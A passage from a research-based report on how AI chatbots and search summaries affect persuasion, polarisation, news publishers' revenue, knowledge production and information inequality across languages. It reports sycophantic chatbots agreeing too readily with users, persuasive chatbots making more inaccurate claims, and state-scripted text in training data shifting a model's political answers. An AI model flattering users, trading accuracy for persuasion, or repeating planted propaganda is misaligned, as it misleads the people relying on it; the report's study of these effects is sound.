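| Kim and colleagues | Agreed as an opponent or disagreed as an ally | Affective: fall. Attitude: no change | Affective change gone after four weeks or more |
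| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Spoke for the other party | Affective: fall | Mostly gone after a week |
| Hruschka and Appel | Argued against the participant | Attitude: fall. Affective: fall if the chatbot was receptive | Measured after the chat |
| Zhu and colleagues | Debated or discussed an issue | Both: fall, mainly when participants defended their own view | Measured within sessions 14 days apart |
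| Walter | Tried to persuade | Attitude: fall | Lasted a month |

### More persuasive, less accurate

A chatbot that can talk people out of extreme views could also talk people into them. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, is the largest test of what makes chatbots persuasive. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that the study covered almost 77,000 people in Britain, 19 AI models and more than 700 political issues. The researchers measured how much conversations changed people's opinions and checked the accuracy of nearly half a million claims the chatbots made.

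The chatbots were most persuasive when they filled their arguments with facts and evidence. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and certain instructions made it 27% more persuasive. These gains are relative, so if an ordinary conversation moved people by four points on a 100-point scale, a 51% gain would raise that to about six. Tailoring arguments to personal information about the user had much less effect than training or instructions, and using a larger model didn't make a large difference either.

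However, the more information the chatbots gave, the less accurate they tended to be. A person can check one or two claims in a conversation but not twenty, so a long list of facts may persuade people partly because they can't check it. Even an organisation that trained a chatbot to reduce polarisation could end up spreading false claims if it judged the chatbot only by how far people's views moved.

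Information seems to matter more than friendliness in several of these experiments. One-sided facts drove the rise in extremity that Rathje and colleagues found, and Lira Luttges and colleagues found that information, more than friendliness, distinguished their opposing chatbots from the control chatbots. Whether a chatbot divides people may therefore depend more on which facts it gives to whom than on how friendly it is.

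Persuasion is also different from polarisation. If one chatbot persuades everyone to support closing the pool, disagreement falls, whether or not closing it is a good idea. If supporters and opponents each run a chatbot that mostly reaches people who already agree with them, disagreement may rise. According to LSE, the researchers worry that groups with few resources could train their own persuasive models and avoid large companies' safeguards.

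### From experiments to everyday use

Most of these experiments tested chatbots that researchers had designed for a purpose. Ordinary chatbots may behave differently, and the evidence on them is mixed. In the number task, an ordinary chatbot had the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the ordinary version moderated people's choices, and Burn-Murdoch found that ordinary chatbots gave fairly moderate answers on politics. These results are compatible, since a chatbot can give moderate answers to policy questions and still agree too readily with a user's theory about something else.

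The opposing chatbots reduced hostility among people who had been assigned to them, but in everyday life people choose whom to talk to, and few would choose a chatbot that speaks for the party they dislike. Participants preferred sycophantic chatbots when Rathje and colleagues gave them a choice. If companies let users pick a chatbot's personality or politics, the people who would benefit most from having their views challenged may be the least likely to pick a chatbot that challenges them.

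People also use chatbots repeatedly, so it matters how long each effect lasts. In the simple model, one conversation moves the user from 0.8 to 0.76. If the changes last, ten conversations move her to about 0.48. If she drifts all the way back between conversations, she starts the eleventh at 0.8. Duration also matters for a chatbot that makes people more extreme, so follow-ups after a week or a month are more informative than another measurement right after a chat.

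Pew's figures on election use suggest that many people rarely discuss politics with chatbots. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that most people will go on consuming little political news, and that AI is more likely to reinforce their habits than to cause lasting changes in opinion on a large scale. But the people who follow the news most closely are also the most likely to get it from chatbots, and they often have strong political views. AI could therefore affect how partisan the most politically active people are, even if the average citizen hardly changes.

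## What happens to the producers of new information when AI answers in their place?

When an AI assistant uses the local paper's article to answer questions about the swimming pool, the paper still has to pay its reporter but gets fewer visits. It may then send nobody to the next council meeting, leaving assistants with no article to draw on when residents ask what happened. This is the feared result of the paradox of reuse.

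Information is hard to sell because people who haven't paid for it can learn it from someone who has. In *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) call advertising "a peculiar, but workable, solution" for news. Articles attracted readers, and readers attracted advertisers, who paid for the reporting. In a 2026 newspaper article, *AI and the Future of Humanity's Knowledge*, they concede that the old system was slow, imperfect and unequal, but argue that its incentives kept people producing knowledge. Forums and Wikipedia rely on volunteers, who need questions to answer and readers to write for.

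There is good evidence that AI reduces visits and contributions. It is much less certain whether AI also reduces the amount of new information, and arguments about this are based mostly on economic models.

### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing there. The estimate comes from del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, who studied the six months after ChatGPT's release. Activity on the site had already been falling, so comparing activity before and after the release would have overstated ChatGPT's effect. The researchers instead compared Stack Overflow with forums where ChatGPT should have made less difference: Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, because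 early ChatGPT was poor at mathematics.

Suppose weekly posts fall from 100 to 60 on Stack Overflow and from 100 to 80 on the comparison forums. The researchers would expect 80 posts on Stack Overflow without ChatGPT, and 60 is 25% below that. The method removes any decline that all the forums share, but not the effect of something that happened only to Stack Overflow, such as its ban on AI-written answers in December 2022. Some people on the comparison forums also used ChatGPT, which would make the estimate of its effect too low.

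When posts fell, the researchers found no significant change in their quality, as measured by users' votes, and experienced users cut back about as much as beginners. This suggests that the missing posts were not all repeats of old questions, whose loss would be harmless. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe what may be lost. An engineer who tracks down a rare fault benefits mainly from getting her own system working again. A clear public account of the solution would help many others but bring her little, and if she solves the problem in a private conversation with an assistant, she may never write one.

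Wikipedia shows a similar pattern. Lyu and colleagues compared articles similar to what ChatGPT would write with articles that differed from it. According to Acemoglu and colleagues' summary, people read and wrote less where ChatGPT was an effective substitute. The comparison helps to rule out a general loss of interest in Wikipedia as the cause. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported in October 2025 that page views by people were about 8% lower than a year earlier, but that figure doesn't show how much of the fall, if any, is due to AI rather than other causes, such as young people using social media to find information.

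### Fewer clicks from search

AI search summaries reach many more people than chatbots do, so publishers could lose more visits to them. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) cites a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which Google's AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 39.8% and increased the number of searches that ended without a click by 34.5%. If no search led to more than one click, these percentages imply that about 54% of searches ended without a click when no overview appeared, and about 72% when overviews were available. Google has long shown short answers, weather forecasts and extracts from pages among its results, and these also save people a visit.

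The effect on a publisher depends on how often AI summaries appear in the searches that lead to its site. Xu and colleagues found them on 13.7% of trending searches but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Suppose that a summary cuts clicks by 39.8% wherever it appears, and that all searches would otherwise get equally many clicks. A site that depends on trending searches, as a publisher of breaking news might, would then lose about 5% of its search visits, while one that mostly answers questions, such as a site with advice on tax or gardening, would lose about 26%.

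Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports a smaller estimate from a British study by the polling company Ipsos for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers. The study found that an AI Overview made people 18% less likely to click through to a source. When asked what they would do, 34% of people said they would click at least one source in a Google search with an overview, compared with 26% of ChatGPT users. These stated intentions are weaker evidence than recorded clicks. The AOP also has an interest in showing harm, although its estimate is less than half the size of the experiment's.

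Traffic figures for whole publishers vary even more. Reeves reports that referral traffic to premium British publishers fell by an average of 7.1% in the first half of 2025, with wide differences between subjects. Liu and Zhu report a much larger fall across hundreds of sites, using figures from Piano, which sells subscription software to publishers. Search traffic fell by 36% in 2025, total audience by 9% and revenue by 16%, but each remaining search visitor brought in 31% more from new subscriptions.

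Piano's 16% fall may cover only new subscriptions sold to people who arrived from search, not the publishers' whole revenue. If 64% of the search visitors remain and each is worth 31% more, they bring in about 84% of the earlier sum, which is the same 16% fall. Either way, the visitors who disappeared seem to have been worth less than those who stayed.

AI doesn't account for the whole decline in traffic. Britain and the United States both held general elections in 2024, so people had less reason to look for political news in 2025. Google also changes how it ranks pages, and some publishers put more of their articles behind paywalls. The field experiment is better evidence that AI summaries reduce clicks, because it compares similar people with and without the summaries. But it doesn't measure how much reporting publishers can still afford. Many newspapers were cutting staff long before ChatGPT,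 and none of these studies measures how many articles went unwritten because of AI.

### When AI takes a newspaper's casual readers

A newspaper that loses readers to AI may change what it reports as well as how much. Liu and Zhu model this with a fixed number of producers. Each can convey only a limited amount of information, which it divides between facts everybody values and details that matter more to some people than others. In the town, everyone wants to know when the pool will close. The swimming club also wants to know where it can train, and a taxpayers' group wants a breakdown of the savings.

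Each producer first chooses its mix of information, then sets a separate price for each reader. These prices represent revenue from targeted advertising. Each reader then chooses one source. AI is free and equally useful to everyone. It gives the reader either the full truth or noise, and she can't tell which. Its reliability is the probability that it gives her the truth.

The value of a source to a reader, leaving out a constant, is:

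value of a newspaper = γ√x + √(1 − x) × cos(d)

value of AI = reliability × √(2(γ² + 1))

x is the share of the paper's capacity that goes to shared facts, and γ is how much readers care about those facts. The angle d measures how far the reader's interests are from the paper's, from 0° for a perfect match to 180° for opposite interests. When γ is 1, the value of AI is twice its reliability.

Suppose γ is 1 and the town has two papers with opposite audiences. Without AI, each paper gives 71% of its capacity to shared facts. A perfectly matched reader gets a value of 1.38 from her own paper and 0.31 from its rival, so her paper can charge her the difference, 1.07. A reader halfway between the papers gets 0.84 from either and pays nothing, because the papers compete for her.

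AI has no effect until its value passes 0.31, at a reliability of about 0.15. Above that, it is the loyal reader's best alternative to her paper, so the paper has to charge her less, but nobody switches and the articles stay the same. At a reliability of about 0.42, AI is worth 0.84 and begins to attract the readers in the middle. The papers printed so many shared facts partly to win those readers, so once they leave, each paper shifts its articles towards the interests of its remaining readers.

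The formulas in the paper give the following results for two and four producers when γ is 1.

| | Two producers | Four producers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability at which AI starts to lower prices | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Reliability at which readers start to switch to AI | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Capacity for shared facts without AI | 71% | 55% |
| Capacity for shared facts at a reliability of 0.65 | 53% | 53% |
| Readers who use AI at a reliability of 0.65 | 63% | 26% |

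The shift is smaller with four producers, which is why Liu and Zhu conclude that competition weakens the effect. But in this example, the four producers don't end up with more shared facts than the two. Competition had already reduced the facts they shared, because they specialised to stand apart from one another, so AI had less left to change.

Liu and Zhu use "content polarisation" to mean that each newspaper gives the same audience more of what it particularly wants, not that it takes more extreme positions. Journalism becomes more partisan if those readers want it to, but they may just as well want sport or restaurant reviews. The effect is also limited. When γ is 1, the share devoted to shared facts can't fall below half, however many readers leave.

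The result depends most on who switches to AI. In the model, AI is equally useful to everyone, so it attracts the people whom existing papers serve worst. Piano's figures fit this, since the search visitors who disappeared seem to have been the less valuable ones. The Reuters Institute's survey suggests the opposite, because the keenest news consumers were the most likely to get news from chatbots, although many of them also use newspapers. If AI mostly drew away loyal partisans, perhaps by flattering them, the remaining audience would be more mixed and papers would have more reason to print shared facts.

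Publishers seem to be turning to their most loyal readers. In a 2026 survey of 90 publishers by Digiday and Braze, which Liu and Zhu cite, respondents emphasised newsletters for members, podcasts, personalised content and their own research and data. This fits the model, but it would also fit any other account of publishers who can no longer count on search traffic. Original research may also contain many shared facts.

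In an extension of the model, AI becomes less reliable when producers publish fewer shared facts. Producers then have a reason to withhold such facts even before they lose any readers, because doing so weakens AI as a competitor. In another extension, people's judgements of the same event have less in common once AI attracts readers. That result depends partly on the assumption that AI makes independent errors for each person. If everyone received much the same answer, as Matthews expects, their judgements could become more alike.

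The model doesn't cover AI with a reliability above 0.71, which would be worth more than a newspaper even to a perfectly matched reader. It also leaves out newspaper closures.

### How the supply of news could collapse

In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, the supply of news can disappear. Producers choose how much new information to make and earn money only when people visit them directly. People spend a share of their time, λ, with AI and other intermediaries, and producers earn nothing from that time. Information becomes outdated as the world changes, so the stock of useful information lasts only if producers replace it as quickly as it loses value.

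In the example that the researchers use for their graphs, with Q as the stock of useful information, the amounts per period are:

new information = (1 − λ) × Q³ × e^(−0.6Q)

information that becomes outdated = 0.75 × Q

The first formula rises and then falls as the stock of knowledge grows. When people know very little, new information is hard to produce and use. For example, a reporter who has never seen a council budget can't tell what is odd about this year's. When people already know a lot, the easy stories have been reported and another story adds little.

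If intermediaries take 40% of people's time and the stock of information is 5 units, producers make 0.6 × 125 × 0.0498, or about 3.7, units of new information. About 3.7 units also become outdated, so the stock stays level. If intermediaries take 60%, producers replace at most 80% of what becomes outdated, whatever the size of the stock, so the stock shrinks towards zero.

| Share of time that intermediaries take | Stock that lasts | Stock below which it collapses |
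|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 60% | 0 | any stock collapses |

Going from 20% to 40% shrinks the stock by about a fifth, while going even slightly above 50% eventually reduces it to zero. The decline is self-reinforcing because new information is harder to produce when there is less existing information. The last column also shows that the system becomes fragile before it collapses. At 50%, a temporary shock that took the stock from 3.5 to 3.1 would start a permanent decline.

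These numbers are illustrative, so the 50% threshold is not a forecast. Li (2025), in *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms"*, objects that the paper gives no realistic estimate of how large the effects might be. The possibility of collapse also depends on Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's assumption that the value of new information, relative to its cost, falls to zero as existing information disappears. If a reporter could start from nothing at a reasonable cost, production would recover, because any news would be scarce and attract readers.

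AI also makes the existing stock of information easier to use, which the table does not account for. The researchers measure how well informed people are by multiplying the stock by an efficiency factor, γ (unrelated to the γ in Liu and Zhu's model). They show that a rise in efficiency can eventually leave people better or worse informed. If the value and cost of new information depend on this product, as they do in the paper's illustration, the break-even point can be calculated. With the curve above, what people know depends on (1 − λ) × γ. An assistant that raises λ from 20% to 40% must therefore raise γ by a third to leave people as well informed as before, since 0.8 / 0.6 is about 1.33.

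This is close to the threshold that Li asks for, though it holds only for one invented curve. She also wants the theory to separate two effects of an intermediary. It takes readers from publishers, but it can also increase interest in the news and send some readers to the original source. Earlier studies found that news aggregators such as Google News could increase visits to publishers. AI is less likely to do so, because a good answer leaves less reason to click. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet suggest that AI's mistakes currently protect publishers, since people who can't fully trust an answer still check the source. By this argument, more accurate assistants would be worse for the supply of news.

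The model also covers lies, which are cheaper to produce than true reports but attract only readers who can't tell the difference. In the simple case the researchers analyse, lies are profitable only if their cost, as a fraction of the cost of a true report, is less than the share of readers who can't recognise them. Suppose that share is 40%. If a false article costs 40% as much as a true one, producers publish only true ones. If AI lowers the relative cost to 35%, about 35% of new information is false, and at a relative cost of 30%, 59% is false.

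We should be cautious about the model because it predicts such a large response to a small fall in cost. The response is large partly because producers in the model lose nothing later when readers discover a lie. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet acknowledge that adding reputation might matter a lot. AI could also help readers recognise lies, which would have the opposite effect. They think AI currently does more to help people hide lies, but call this an open question. Dolezal and colleagues' small fact-check found no significant rise in false claims as AI text spread.

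Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, get a similar result from a different assumption about labour. In their model, AI replaces workers who make low-quality content but only assists those who make high-quality content, and these workers remain expensive to employ. Low-quality content then grows faster than consumers would want. The assumption would fail if AI could also do the work behind high-quality content, such as finding documents and checking them against one another.

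### Why people might stop learning

Acemoglu and colleagues study how ordinary people learn rather than professional reporting. In their model, everyone needs general knowledge, such as how different investments work, and knowledge of their own circumstances, such as how much risk they can bear. People choose how much effort to put into learning, and the same effort improves both kinds of knowledge. Their discoveries also add to the general knowledge that the next group of people inherits, but each person's contribution is so small that nobody considers it when deciding how much effort to make.

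When an AI agent gives people accurate advice about their own circumstances, they have less need to learn, so they learn less. Each of them is better off at first. But general knowledge grows more slowly, while changes in the world keep making old knowledge outdated. Later generations have good personal advice but less of the general knowledge they need to use it.

Whether this ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to incentives, which economists measure with an elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, a 10% fall in the reward for learning reduces effort by 10%; at an elasticity of 4, by about 34%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that general knowledge can become trapped at zero if the elasticity is above 4, but not if it is below.

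The number 4 comes from what happens when very little knowledge is left. Suppose the stock falls to a quarter of its size. The reward for effort then halves, while the effort needed to maintain the smaller stock falls to a sixteenth. With an elasticity of 3, people cut their effort to an eighth, which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 5, they cut it to a thirty-second, which is too little, and knowledge keeps falling.

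Above an elasticity of 4, a society with moderately accurate AI can keep its knowledge if it starts with enough, but once AI passes a certain accuracy, knowledge disappears regardless of the starting level. Below 4, this collapse does not occur, but more accurate AI still lowers the long-run stock of general knowledge. In both cases, long-run welfare is highest at an intermediate level of accuracy. The MIT Stone Center summarises the model's policy implication as a temporary moratorium on AI agents to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy.

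That is a drastic policy to base on a number nobody has measured. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* makes this objection and calls the policy politically infeasible. An elasticity of 4 is a very strong response, but doctors, for example, have to complete years of training however good their software is. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves say that professional standards lower the elasticity.

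Their main model also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge, and that personal advice is worthless without general knowledge. An extension of the model shows that if AI can discover general facts, knowledge needn't fall to zero when people stop learning. The assumption that AI adds no general knowledge is already doubtful in science, where AI has helped researchers to design new proteins. It is more plausible for local news, because AI can't work out from old data how the council voted last night unless somebody records it.

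In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the people in the model are identical and that generations don't overlap. Real communities include older people who have learned a great deal and can teach others. She argues that adding them would change the model's results about stability. They could slow a decline, but they might not prevent one if the younger people they teach never use the knowledge.

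Better sharing of what people have learned doesn't require limits on AI, and in the model it always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. AI might do some of this sharing, but whether it helps depends on how the system is designed. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model AI systems that pool people's beliefs. They find that when such a system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning. Systems trained on local or specialised data do improve it, and replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one subject.

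### When cheap answers leave out rare knowledge

Knowledge could also become narrower even if people keep learning as much as before. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates a community whose members can learn in the traditional way, pay less to learn from AI, or not learn at all. Traditional learning can turn up any idea, including rare ones, while AI offers only ideas close to the average. Here people lose rare material because of what they choose to read, whereas in model collapse AI systems lose it.

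The simulation represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. Each learner draws one sample from the curve, and the 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge. Learners get larger rewards when their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth, which gives them a reason to look for neglected ideas. They gradually learn which method has brought larger rewards.

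Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). After nine generations, the gap is 0.09 when AI costs as much as traditional learning, 0.22 when AI is 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it is 50% cheaper. The gap is smaller if people learn more quickly which method is more worthwhile. So the harm comes from both low prices and slow learning, because people pick the cheaper source before they notice what it leaves out.

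The size of the effect depends heavily on how much AI omits. In the main simulation, AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which is over 40% of what a traditional learner might find. When the cut-off is two standard deviations, so that only very rare ideas disappear, the effect is minimal. An assistant that mentions one theory of inflation fits the main simulation, while one that outlines several and links to each fits the version with the wider cut-off. People can also ask an assistant for unusual views, which the simulated learners can't do.

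The progressive decline also requires new generations that mistake what the public currently knows for everything there is to know. Without them, the community loses rare ideas once and the loss doesn't grow. Peterson suggests that these generations could also be successive AI systems, as when someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article based on AI-edited pages. The narrowing could then happen within a few years.

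### Data that would test the models

To find out which of these models is right, researchers would need to measure what producers publish and what people learn, because figures for visits can't distinguish between them. Piano's data, for example, fit both a newspaper that specialises and one that declines. Researchers could compare subjects, languages or countries that got AI summaries early with similar ones that got them later.

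| Model | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Zhu | Publishers that lose casual readers to AI print fewer widely useful facts, and the change is largest where few publishers compete | Publishers that lose many readers keep the same mix as those that lose few |
| Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet | Original reporting falls most on subjects where AI takes the most visits | Reporting holds up despite lost visits, or AI brings publishers new readers |
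| Acemoglu and colleagues | People with accurate AI advice learn and share much less, and the next group of learners knows less as a result | Effort responds only weakly to incentives, or AI adds general knowledge faster than people stop adding it |
| Peterson | The range of ideas that people use narrows further with each new group of AI users | The range narrows once and then stays level, or people return to traditional sources |

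Some of these quantities could be measured. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call for measurements of the share of advertising revenue that intermediaries take, the share of readers who can recognise lies and the relative cost of producing lies. By Ofcom's figures, intermediaries account for about 36% of the time British adults spend on news, but some of that time leads to a visit to a publisher, and the figure is a poor guide to how much of the money intermediaries take.

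The elasticity of learning effort is harder to estimate. An experiment could vary an assistant's accuracy and record how much people study, but it would be hard to infer effort over a career from a few weeks of study. Even a good estimate below 4 would rule out the trap but not a slower loss of knowledge.

### Licensing fees and trusted brands

If AI companies paid for the reporting they use, their answers could help fund new reporting even when readers didn't click through to the source. Fortune (2026) quotes Stiglitz linking the failure to pay to a paradox that he and Sanford Grossman described in 1980. If market prices already reflect all known information, investors have no reason to pay for research, and the information behind the prices disappears. An AI assistant that gives away everything a newspaper reports creates the same problem.

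The example from Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model suggests how large the payments would have to be. When intermediaries take 60% of people's time, producers earn 40% of what they would earn if everyone visited them directly, and the stock of information collapses. Producers need about 50% to prevent this, so intermediaries would have to pay them about 17% of what the same time would earn on a publisher's own site. The rate would have to be about 67% to bring producers back to the 80% they earned when intermediaries took only a fifth of people's time. In this example, a modest fee could therefore prevent the collapse but still leave much less news than before.

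The form of the payment matters as much as the amount. A single fee for a newspaper's archive adds to the paper's income, but it doesn't make its next report on a council meeting any more profitable. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) proposes a market in which AI companies pay for the pieces of information that their answers use. One obstacle is that buyers can't judge information until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to buy it. Another is that other sites copy original reporting almost at once, so a payment could go to one of them instead of the newspaper that did the work.

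Bargaining power will also affect who gets paid. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that weaker producers in competitive markets won't be able to profit from their information, and proposes that producers negotiate together. An AI company can easily do without any one local newspaper, but not without all of them. Li notes that the European Union and Canada already require large platforms to pay news publishers, under laws written with search and social media in mind.

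Competition between AI companies could make them less likely to pay their sources voluntarily. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet point out that a monopolist would have a reason to keep its sources in business, because it would suffer if they disappeared. A company with many rivals pays the whole fee for reporting but shares the benefit with them.

Fees would do less to solve the problem that Acemoglu and colleagues describe. If an AI company pays the owner of a forum, the volunteers who write the answers gain nothing unless the owner passes the money on. Even then, someone who got the answer from an assistant may not think of posting it. A tool that offered to turn a solved problem into a public post, with the user's permission, would address this more directly.

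Trusted publishers are less exposed because their readers come to them without a search engine. This may be why the total audience in Piano's data fell only 9% when search traffic fell 36%. Fear of fakes can strengthen this habit, as it did among readers of *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, who visited more often after an exercise on AI-generated images. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, such loyalty lowers λ and so supports the production of news. But in Liu and Zhu's model, a publisher left with only its loyal readers prints fewer of the facts that everyone needs, so a newspaper could survive on loyalty and still become less useful to the wider public.

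## Who gets worse information from AI, and who gets better?

Even if reporters keep covering the council and AI assistants pass on their reporting, residents may not benefit equally. Some never use an assistant, and others use one but can't tell when it is wrong. Some ask in a language that the assistant handles badly, or about a place that hardly appears in its training data. These inequalities need different remedies. Free access helps people who can't afford an assistant, but it doesn't supply facts missing from the model's training data.

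### The knowledge gap and the digital divide

In 1970, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien proposed the knowledge gap hypothesis. It holds that as more information reaches a society, people of higher socioeconomic status tend to pick it up faster, so information can widen inequality. Suppose that, of ten facts about the pool closure, well-off residents know five and poorer residents know four. After the council sends everyone a leaflet, the well-off residents know nine and the poorer residents know six. Both groups have learned something, but the gap between them has grown from one fact to three.

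Later researchers studied the digital divide, which is inequality in who has access to digital technology and how they use it. Morisco (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap Perspective*, argues that generative AI adds a gap in how well people evaluate answers. Search engine users have to find and choose sources, but assistant users get a finished text and have to judge whether it is plausible. Morisco assumes that more educated people will question such texts more often and less educated people will rely on them more directly. The paper is purely theoretical and offers no data on either point.

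Knowledge of the subject may matter more than schooling. In Zhou, Chen and colleagues' sessions, a health professional questioned a slanted answer about opioids, but no member of the public did. A history professor, though highly educated, might have missed the slant too. AI could also narrow the gap, because a resident who would otherwise give up on reading a council budget can ask for a simpler explanation as often as she likes.

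### Who uses AI

In the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, chatbot use rose with income, from 41% of lower-income Americans to 49% of middle-income and 66% of upper-income Americans. Use differed even more by age, from 66% of adults under 30 to 23% of those 65 and over. Among people who didn't use chatbots, six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason and fewer than a third gave not knowing how, so free access alone would not close these gaps.

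People who never open a chatbot still see AI search summaries, which failed more often than chatbots in NPR's test. If lower-income people get AI answers mainly through search, they may be getting less reliable ones, although the survey doesn't show this.

Men and women used chatbots at nearly the same rate (50% and 47%), but 22% of men were extremely or very confident in using them, compared with 15% of women. Confidence is a poor measure of skill, though, since the most confident users may also check the answers least.

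The gap in generative AI use between countries is growing. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that the gap between the Global North and the Global South rose from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points during 2025. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports a gap of 12.1 points in the first quarter of 2026, when 27.5% of working-age people in the North and 15.4% in the South used generative AI. Microsoft estimates these shares from data its own products collect, adjusted for differences between countries. Its figure for the United States is 31.3%, well below Pew's 49%, partly because Microsoft counts use within a single quarter.

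A gap in percentage points normally widens while a technology is spreading, and it can close later. Use also depends on how well the tools work. Microsoft found some of the fastest growth in use in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, and attributes part of it to models getting better at Asian languages.

### The same question in another language

The best-known comparison of languages is NewsGuard's *AI's Multilingual Failure* (2025), which tested ten chatbots in seven languages. The chatbots failed on 55% of prompts in Russian, 51% in Chinese, 48% in Spanish, 43% in English and German, 39% in Italian and 34% in French. NewsGuard presented this as evidence that chatbots spread misinformation more readily in languages other than English, although they failed less often in French and Italian than in English. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025)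 explains that a "failure" could also be a refusal to answer, so these percentages are not rates of false claims.

NewsGuard blames the sources available in each language. Where state media dominate and independent media are few, chatbots repeat what they find. This could explain the results in Russian and Chinese, but it fits Spanish less well, because many Spanish-speaking countries have independent newspapers and broadcasters.

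A newer test counted only false answers and left out prompts written to produce propaganda. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, asked 11 chatbots about ten false claims that favoured China. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence when asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, but in Mandarin it said yes and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

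The difference between English and Mandarin is less certain because it rests on only ten claims. Three of the chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, did worse in English than in Mandarin. The subject of the claim mattered more than the language. In English, chatbots repeated 33% of the claims about Taiwan but 15% of those aimed at the West, and in Mandarin the shares were 38% and 25%. Lin and Blachez suggest that few international outlets cover local Taiwanese news, which leaves a gap for Chinese state media to fill.

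The chatbot people use also matters. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Most of the gap came from refusals to answer on subjects Beijing considers sensitive, but a refusal still doesn't tell someone who relies on the chatbot that the claim is false.

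On less political subjects, the language gap can be very small. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models on 433 questions in electrical and computer engineering, in both Persian and English. The models scored between 0.2 percentage points lower and 2.5 points higher in English. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the test could have missed a gap smaller than about five points. Even so, each model got 14% to 20% of the questions right in one language and wrong in the other.

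### How state-controlled text enters training data

Assistants can pick up state media through web search, and their underlying models can also learn from it in training. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this second route in China, where the government scripts some newspaper articles and directs newspapers to print them. The wording then spreads to other websites, which Common Crawl archives and developers use to build training datasets. State outlets often don't charge readers, so their articles are easier to collect than independent journalism behind a paywall.

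The researchers compared about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset. About 3.1 million documents in the dataset (1.64%) shared long passages with those articles, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the text.

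Among documents that mentioned a Chinese leader or political institution, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the name. (Lin and Blachez describe this as almost a quarter of the content about Chinese leaders and institutions, but 24% is the figure for the single highest keyword.)

AI companies keep their training data secret, so Waight and colleagues tested commercial models indirectly. They picked 20-word phrases typical of state media and gave each model the first ten words. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, a share at least as high as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general. This suggests the state's wording appeared many times in the models' training data.

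To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers trained Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, further on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 articles it called China a democracy. Other state-controlled news about similar events had a weaker effect, so the change didn't come merely from training on Chinese text about China. But the researchers warn in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that recently added documents influence a model more than older ones. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of the same text in ordinary training.

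Commercial models show the pattern this explanation predicts. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they picked the Chinese answer about half the time, as they would by chance.

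Waight and colleagues then looked at 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less free a country's press, the more often models described its government more favourably in that language than in English. In countries with a free press, the two answers were about equally favourable, or the local-language one was slightly less so. Companies have since replaced the models used in the original tests, but Good Authority reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5. *Cross-National Audit*, part of the study's companion website, extends the test to 2026 models from several other companies. It leaves out questions that a model refused to answer, which matters most for DeepSeek V4 Pro because it refused a third of the questions.

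The comparison across countries shows a correlation, and people writing in their own language may describe their government more favourably for reasons other than state control. The Chinese experiments make state control a more convincing explanation, although the researchers acknowledge that no single study proves it. The measure counts how often one answer is more favourable than another, but not by how much or whether either is false.

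### Facts that models don't know in any language

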